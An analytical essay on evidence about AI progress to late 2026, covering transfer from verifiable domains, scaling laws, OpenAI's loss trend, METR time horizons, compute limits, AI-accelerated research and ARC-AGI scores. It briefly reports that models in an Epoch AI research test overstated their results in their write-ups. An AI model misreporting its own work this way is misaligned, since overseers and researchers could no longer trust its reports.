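On hard problems, even a fairly good judge would mostly reward bad answers that it mistakes for good ones, and the model would get better at producing them. A developer would face this problem when training a model to write business plans with only another model to grade them. A proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem almost entirely.

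A checker helps again after training. If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of being right, then 5,000 independent attempts will include at least one right answer with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A developer who has a checker can discard the failed attempts and keep the proof, but otherwise somebody has to find the right answer among thousands of wrong ones.

None of this shows how far the resulting skill carries over to other fields. Reinforcement learning changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else. It may strengthen habits that are useful anywhere, such as dividing a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction or abandoning a bad approach, but it may also strengthen tricks that work only in proofs.

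After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Mowshowitz quotes him adding that this includes improving AI itself. Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the methods work best where people can test the answers, but they disagree about how much of what matters can be tested.

### Who moved the bar?

Aaronson lost patience with sceptics in September, after the Navier–Stokes result. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* he describes a "neverending shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest dramatic thing, that no one ever denied it, and that they will reconsider when it does something else. He recalls that twenty years earlier even his most cautious colleagues would have accepted AI solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each) as a sign that it was time to panic. He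 thinks honest people should keep to the test they set.

It is fair to demand this of anyone who set such a test. But someone who never thought that proving a theorem would demonstrate general intelligence has not changed their standard by saying so now. Checking the dates helps show whether Marcus changed his.

On 3 September, five days before Quanta Magazine reported the Navier–Stokes solution, Marcus (2026) predicted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the new model would do best in verifiable domains and have "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He traces the prediction back to 2024. Aaronson's complaint doesn't apply to this prediction, which is also the one that matters most for transfer.

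Marcus added the rest of the case later. He raised the possible role of Lean in October, after the 372 results were out, and brought up human guidance and Deep Blue in response to the Riemann proof. Reasons given after an event can be good, but they deserve less credit as predictions. Human guidance is a particularly poor choice for a new standard, because the October results had already shown how much a model could do from one prompt.

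In *Math is hard* (2023), Marcus examined a model trained on 50 million arithmetic records that still got many long multiplications wrong. He wrote in the subtitle that language models "still don't truly understand multiplication", however much data they trained on. He can consistently hold that those models lacked understanding and that the 2026 systems, with better training and a proof checker, are narrow. But if failure at mathematics was evidence against language models in general, success at it should be at least weak evidence in their favour.

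Aaronson's position is closer to this than his tone suggests. He writes that the singularity, the point at which AI starts to transform everything, has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed", and that he still unloads his own dishwasher. Researchers can measure how uneven the gains are by giving models work that is slow or expensive to check, or that can only be checked by judgement.

### Research, proteins and paid work

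AI research is an especially informative case because a model that could do it well might help remove its own weaknesses. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

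Anyone can check a solution to this task by training a network with the new method and measuring whether it improves. But each check took time and money, so the model had to decide which of many possible experiments to run. Sol had done very well on physics questions that someone else had set, but it was not as good at finding a better method. The overstated write-ups are a separate weakness, because a researcher who mistakes a failed experiment for a success will choose the next one badly.

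In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. Still, the agents could evidently write and run the code, so the failure was in how they used that ability.

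One result from biology is more encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models designed new proteins to bind to a chosen target. They did this by reasoning and writing code, whereas protein design is normally done with models built for biology. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

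An 11% success rate is high enough to be useful because a designer needs only one good candidate. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, the probability that a batch of 20 contains at least one that binds is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. The result is also evidence that skill at formal reasoning can help with problems whose answers must be tested by experiment. But specialised models helped to provide sequences and choose candidates, so the result can't be credited to the general models alone. A protein that binds also needs much more development before it could become a working medicine.

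Most paid work has no laboratory test, but two benchmarks from autumn 2025 measured in different ways how well AI does it. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached about 71%.

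The *Remote Labor Index*, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost over $600. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

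All these systems are much older than GPT-6 Astra, so the figures are a starting point for comparison, not a guide to what AI could do in December 2026. They do show how much two measures of "real work" could differ at the same time. GDPval gave the model a well-described task and usually asked for a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The freelance projects were longer, often required the agent to look at or listen to its own output, and counted only if the whole project was acceptable. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad a few months before either benchmark appeared, but whatever produced that result had not yet made agents dependable at freelance work.

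### What would count for or against transfer

Marcus's distinction between verifiable and open-ended work only partly fits these results. Models had become good at office documents by the end of 2025, even though these are hard to check automatically, while Sol and Fable made little progress on a training method, which is easy to check in principle. The models did best when somebody else had defined the task and what would count as finishing it, and worse when they had to decide what was worth trying, keep a long project coherent, or judge their own work honestly. Easy checking helps with all of these abilities but does not replace them.

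The evidence for this pattern is thin. The trials used different models from different months, and two involved only one or two research problems. None tested transfer directly.

Rising scores in several fields at once would not prove that gains in one field carry over to others. New models usually have better pretraining, more tools and more kinds of post-training, so they could improve at both mathematics and office work without one helping the other. In a proper test, developers would give two copies of the same base model the same general post-training, but give only one of them a large amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Experts would then compare the two, without knowing which was which, on new tasks that can't be checked automatically, such as planning a study or handling a difficult client.

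If the copy with extra mathematics did clearly better, that would be direct evidence of transfer. The evidence would be more convincing if the advantage grew with the amount of mathematical training and extended to choosing good problems as well as solving them. Outside the laboratory, it would also be good evidence if a model succeeded at an unseen research question of the kind Epoch AI used and described its results accurately, provided its developers had not trained it on similar research tasks.

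Transfer would look weak if the two copies did equally well. It would also look weak if AI systems kept improving at mathematics while their results on new freelance projects stayed flat, or improved only in the kinds of work for which developers had built training tasks.

People could easily mistake that last outcome for general progress. Developers can hire accountants to write thousands of accounting exercises and detailed marking schemes, then do the same for architecture and insurance. The resulting model might eventually do most of the jobs on any list with very little transfer between fields, and the economic effect could be enormous. But it would still lack a new employee's ability to learn a job for which nobody has prepared thousands of graded examples.

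## How far can the measured trends be extended?

Even if skills carry over poorly between fields, AI could become very capable by improving in every field that developers train it on. To judge whether it will keep improving, researchers mainly track how well models predict text, how they score on many benchmarks combined, and how long a task they can finish. In 2026, OpenAI's models began to improve at prediction several times faster than before, but combined benchmark scores showed no matching change.

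### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, the average of −log p over unseen text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few weights to capture the patterns in text, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too few examples to learn them. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

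Their own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the computation is enough to train about 3.16 times as many weights on 3.16 times as many tokens. The loss then falls to about 1.86.

| Computation | Weights | Tokens | Loss | Fall from the row above |
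|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | – |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the loss above the floor, which leaves less for the next one to remove. A likely reason is that some patterns in text are far more common than others. A small model quickly learns which words tend to follow "the", but a fact that appears once in a billion sentences takes far more text to learn and more weights to store.

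The floor is uncertain, even if the formula describes past training runs well. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and put E, the floor, at about 1.82. Their fit places a model like Chinchilla about 0.16 above the floor, compared with 0.25 in the original fit.

These constants are out of date because they describe one network design trained on one mixture of text, and developers have since changed both. The general shape of the trend has lasted better than the numbers. To keep loss falling at a steady rate, a developer who only scales up has to multiply the computation by ever larger factors.

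### OpenAI's loss breaks its trend

Leading companies rarely publish their pretraining losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use such figures to set common limits on how fast they advance. He calls the loss log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These losses are lower than Chinchilla's partly because OpenAI measured them on its own code, which is more predictable than ordinary text.

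METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the 13 models in the data. Cotra and Denain found that two straight lines fitted the losses, with a break in February 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. With other ways of fitting the trend, the later decline is four to ten times as fast, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

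A forecast depends heavily on which line is extended. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Starting from 0.76, the fast line reaches 0.69 in about five months, while the slow one takes more than three years. The fast line cannot continue for long, though, because in under five years it would reach a loss of zero, which is impossible.

Part of the break could come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions that the figures may not correct for a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's losses on a file total 910 and the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, for an average loss of 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally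 well averages 1.01. Without a correction, such a change would have hidden some of the improvement after GPT-4 and made the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised another concern, that recent models do better on a test made of code because they train on more code. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with public weights on web text, code and miscellaneous data in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and found that the results for all three agreed closely. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, but Ivanov did not have access to OpenAI's models.

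A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the break coincides with a base model nicknamed Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. By this account, it solved its training problems, applied a backlog of improvements made by people, and then used computing power it had been unable to use well before. gw does not claim to know this happened, but thinks anyone proposing a more dramatic cause should first rule out this explanation.

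If gw is right, the average rate over the slow and fast years best predicts future progress. Loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76 in about three and a half years, an average of 0.043 a year. At that rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over a year and a half.

Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company without a backlog would have less catching up to do. The two companies used different test data, so their losses cannot be compared directly.

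Both curves plot loss against time, which makes them poor evidence for the strict reading, in which scaling alone is enough. A fall in loss could come from a bigger training run, a better training recipe or both. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as proof that pretraining still brings gains, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. Without that chart, we know that OpenAI's losses fell quickly in 2026 but not how much each unit of computation reduced them.

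### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI's data provide a good test of how well loss predicts ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broad index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, which produces the index, has also listed o3 at 147, but the gap is about 20 points either way.

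To judge the size of that gap, it helps to know how such an index works. For a mathematics index on a similar scale, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit thousands of results. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises that to 73%, and another to 88%. Epoch AI then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

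This method can rank models that took different tests, which matters because new models quickly get nearly everything right on old tests. But a ten-point gain has no fixed meaning, unlike a ten-degree rise in temperature. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, only 16 points above GPT-5. So the step from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss, was bigger on this scale than 13 months of later progress. Astra's single score also obscures differences between subjects. It scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

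Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit mainly because large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with almost no change in loss, as it did at Anthropic and as o3 illustrates. A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan nevertheless calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

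Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses. He fitted an equation that predicts a reasoning model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date:

score = c₀ + c₁ × loss + c₂ × date

Among models with equal loss, newer ones scored higher, by 6.9 points per year, so loss does not capture everything that affects scores. The best models with public weights improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About half of that progress (plausible range 35% to 75%) would therefore have happened even with loss held fixed. The data cover only 18 months, and results may differ at the most advanced companies.

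If better prediction accounts for a good share of capability, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should have shown up in Epoch AI's index and METR's own, but it appeared in neither. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested, in a note that Techkoll describes, that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that makes good use of a long chain of thought can do better on a benchmark even if its base model is no better at predicting text. Loss does not measure this ability, but both indices can reflect it because they allow long outputs.

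On this account, OpenAI's progress from 2024 to 2025 came mostly from better use of long answers, and its progress in 2026 relied more on better base models. Overall progress could then be smooth even though each source contributed in a burst. METR offers this only as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its research reports. Companies could easily test the hypothesis with data they already have, by comparing old and new models at several fixed answer lengths.

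### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Even an exact prediction of a future model's loss would leave open what the model could do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) argued that some abilities may be impossible to predict because they are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply once models reached that size.

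Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. The tests gave no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit. A model that gets each digit right with probability p gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵, so as p rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, most of the sudden jumps turned into gradual improvement. The sudden failures on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles have a similar explanation.

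Both sides are partly right. The underlying skill may improve smoothly, which makes the jump in performance less mysterious, but four correct digits out of five are useless to someone who needs the right total on an invoice. A forecaster can foresee the jump only by measuring the right underlying skill beforehand, and it is often unclear which skill that is.

Multiple-choice scores can also stay the same while the loss on the right answers falls. A model might give the right option a probability of 30% and a tempting wrong one 35%. More training could raise these to 40% and 45%, lowering the loss on the right answer, but the model would still choose the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options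 change, which the overall loss provides little information about.

Predictions for single tasks are therefore unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined earlier data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the setup, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely. Averages over many tasks are more predictable because deviations in opposite directions cancel out. Ivanov's equation, for example, explained about 90% of the variation in combined scores.

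A good forecast of average performance is not enough to predict general intelligence, because the average can rise while one essential ability does not improve. When OpenAI published its losses, Yudkowsky said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Neither believers nor sceptics can identify a loss at which general intelligence should arrive or the gains should stop.

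### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI ability in a unit people understand. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones.

To calculate it, METR first pays people with relevant expertise to do the tasks and records their times. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time, which one can write as

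P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long a person takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours. The model itself may take a few minutes.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. If h is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is h × 0.25^(1/k). If k is 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 70 minutes at 80%, which matches the figures Huxiu gave for Astra. At 99%, the same curve gives about 20 seconds. That is too far out to trust the formula, but many jobs require that sort of reliability.

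METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The early reasoning model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Huxiu reported a much shorter horizon of 12 hours for the same model, so the horizon evidently depends on the tasks and test conditions.

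Longer time horizons are harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's autumn update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A five-minute task is cheap to time with dozens of people, but timing a two-month project means paying an expert for two months, and the expert may fail. For its longest tasks, METR therefore relies partly on estimates of how long a person would need.

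In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much such errors matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but all horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts. METR may also have used stronger people for harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

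A bigger problem is that the horizon may not apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data released by OpenAI and Google on how well AI handles tasks inside their own companies. He had to estimate METR horizons from capability scores, and got 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of early September. That was 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the figure for Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

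Some of this gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. Employees may give AI tasks that are badly described or impossible, and they have no reason to give it tasks they expect it to do easily in one attempt. But such tasks are part of real work, so a forecast of what AI can do in a company should start from Naam's estimate, which is in minutes, rather than METR's, which is in hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, the doubling time on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to progress at work.

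METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the pattern from research and paid work, where models did worst when they had to decide what was worth doing.

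### An exponential or an S-curve?

Almost every technology that grows exponentially for a while eventually slows down. Its path then looks like an S, with slow growth, fast growth and a plateau. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

y = K/(1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−n))

Here y is the quantity, starting at 1, n is the number of doubling times that have passed, and K is the ceiling. While y is far below K, it almost exactly doubles each time n increases by 1. The table starts with a time horizon of one hour and compares unlimited growth with two S-curves.

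| Doubling times passed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 5 | 32 hours | 32 hours | 31 hours |
| 7 | 128 hours | 126 hours | 114 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 929 hours | 506 hours |
| 12 | 4,096 hours | 2,906 hours | 804 hours |

At 3.6 months per doubling, five doubling times take a year and a half, and by then the horizon on the lower S-curve is only 3% below the exponential. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect that gap. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just under two hours to just over twenty. Measurements of horizons up to a working week therefore could not show whether AI will go on to complete projects that take a person two years or level off at about six months of human work.

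Extra data help reveal a ceiling only once growth is close enough to it to slow visibly. A smooth exponential so far is therefore equally poor evidence that no ceiling exists and that growth is about to slow. Sceptics who argue that every exponential ends still have to say where this one will end.

Epoch AI met the same problem in April 2026 when it compared eight types of curve, none of which had a ceiling, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to early data and checked how well the curve predicted later results. Three measures had clearly accelerated since 2023: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the second starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also did well, including one that becomes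 infinite on a particular date, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. The three measures that did accelerate are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where machines can check the answers.

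A long exponential can also consist of several S-curves. Ordinary pretraining seemed to slow at OpenAI after GPT-4, but reinforcement learning on reasoning then grew from almost nothing, and in 2026 pretraining picked up again. Extrapolating any one of these methods would have missed the next. This pattern supports the broad reading of "current methods" better than the strict one, since progress depended on finding a new source of gains before the old one faded. Researchers have done this a few times, too few to calculate how likely they are to do it again.

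### What could run short

Both pretraining and reinforcement learning need computation, which depends on chips, electricity and money. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, moving from one row of the scaling-law table to the next takes about 18 months. If growth slowed to 50% a year, it would take nearly six years.

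If each of the 100,000 chips behind Astra needs about 2 kilowatts of electricity, including cooling, the total is 200 megawatts. Ten times as many chips would need 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors, and a hundred times as many would need 20 gigawatts, about twice New York City's peak demand. Newer chips do more work per watt, so computation can grow faster than electricity use. But power plants, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build, and one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

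Funding would limit the growth of training runs before physics did. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. After another eight years at that rate, a single run would cost more than $1 trillion. Investors might pay that much for a system that could do most human work, but only if earlier models had earned enough to make that prospect believable. Growth in spending therefore depends on growth in useful ability, so extrapolating either alone is risky.

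Text is also limited. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. Under Hoffmann's recipe, a training run with about 46,000 times Chinchilla's computation would need that much text. Developers can get more out of this supply by training on the same text several times, or add to it by having models write more. Reinforcement learning also produces its own data, but it works best in domains where answers can be checked, so a shortage of human text would do the most harm in other domains.

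These limits make it unlikely that computation can keep growing at its recent pace for decades, but they don't imply that growth will stop soon. Developers could also get more from each chip by finding better algorithms, and AI systems may be able to help find them.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so readers cannot fully check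 the reasoning.

Other causes could produce the same curve. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, and Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fitted quite well. That still leaves some acceleration to explain, but less than METR's line does.

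Suppose that AI did double the speed of research. Whether the speed will keep rising depends on what else the research needs. If a share w of the time goes to waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, and AI makes everything else m times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1/(w + (1 − w)/m)

Even with infinitely fast researchers, the speedup cannot exceed a factor of 2 when w is one half, or 5 when w is 0.2. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from extra labour would already rule out the claim that computing power is a severe bottleneck. He thinks computing power could still hold research back later, when AI has made the rest of the work much faster.

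Some improvements also show their full value only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a design that saves 10% in a small run but quadruples efficiency in a run 100,000 times larger. AI researchers could not discover the full value of such a design by running many small experiments. Davidson expects the effect on a feedback loop to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months at close to the current scale. He notes, however, that they have not published the data needed to check this.

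In Epoch AI's research test, models were still much better at carrying out experiments than at inventing methods. Faster execution can double the speed of research once. For the speed to keep doubling with the same number of chips, each generation of AI would have to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. A single increase at one company, measured over a year, is too little evidence to tell whether that is happening.

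## What might current methods lack?

A trend can end because the method behind it lacks something that more computation cannot supply. Critics have proposed several such gaps in current models, which they say need far too much data to learn a new skill, stop learning when training ends, do not understand the physical world, cannot follow rules reliably, and are far behind people at physical tasks. Researchers can test most of these claims, and by December 2026 the results varied considerably between claims.

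### Learning a new skill from a few examples

François Chollet set out his definition of intelligence, the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that developers can buy skill at any single task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone says little about intelligence. Without some weighting terms, his formula is

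intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, if two systems reach the same skill at a game but one needed ten times as much prior knowledge and practice, that system is a tenth as intelligent for that game. Chollet defined these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that does a job. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so people can use the definition to design tests but not to score a system directly.

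Chollet thought that language models can retrieve and blend a huge collection of stored patterns but cannot put together a new procedure for an unfamiliar problem. He built ARC-AGI to expose this weakness. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed region with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles assume only knowledge that small children have, such as how to count and recognise objects.

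GPT-3 solved none of the ARC puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. The best score in a public competition rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, according to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs it. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) found that people averaged 64% on a public set of the puzzles.

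ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or make a rule depend on its context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The best competition entry that year scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A year later, four teams passed 85%, and the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions. At each step the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. To score each level, ARC Prize divides a baseline number of actions, set by people playing for the first time, by the number the agent takes. It then squares the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline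 gets a quarter of the credit. The baseline is demanding, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

Models scored very low on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly, but they depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and returns its move.

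| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI found in July why the harness mattered so much. The official software deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI then tested the same weights with software that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

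According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted that companies might use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The standard harness is better for comparing companies, while a company's own harness shows more of what its product can do. ARC Prize also revised five metrics in September, after the Astra launch (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*), so small differences between published figures deserve little weight. Those differences do not affect the main result, reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

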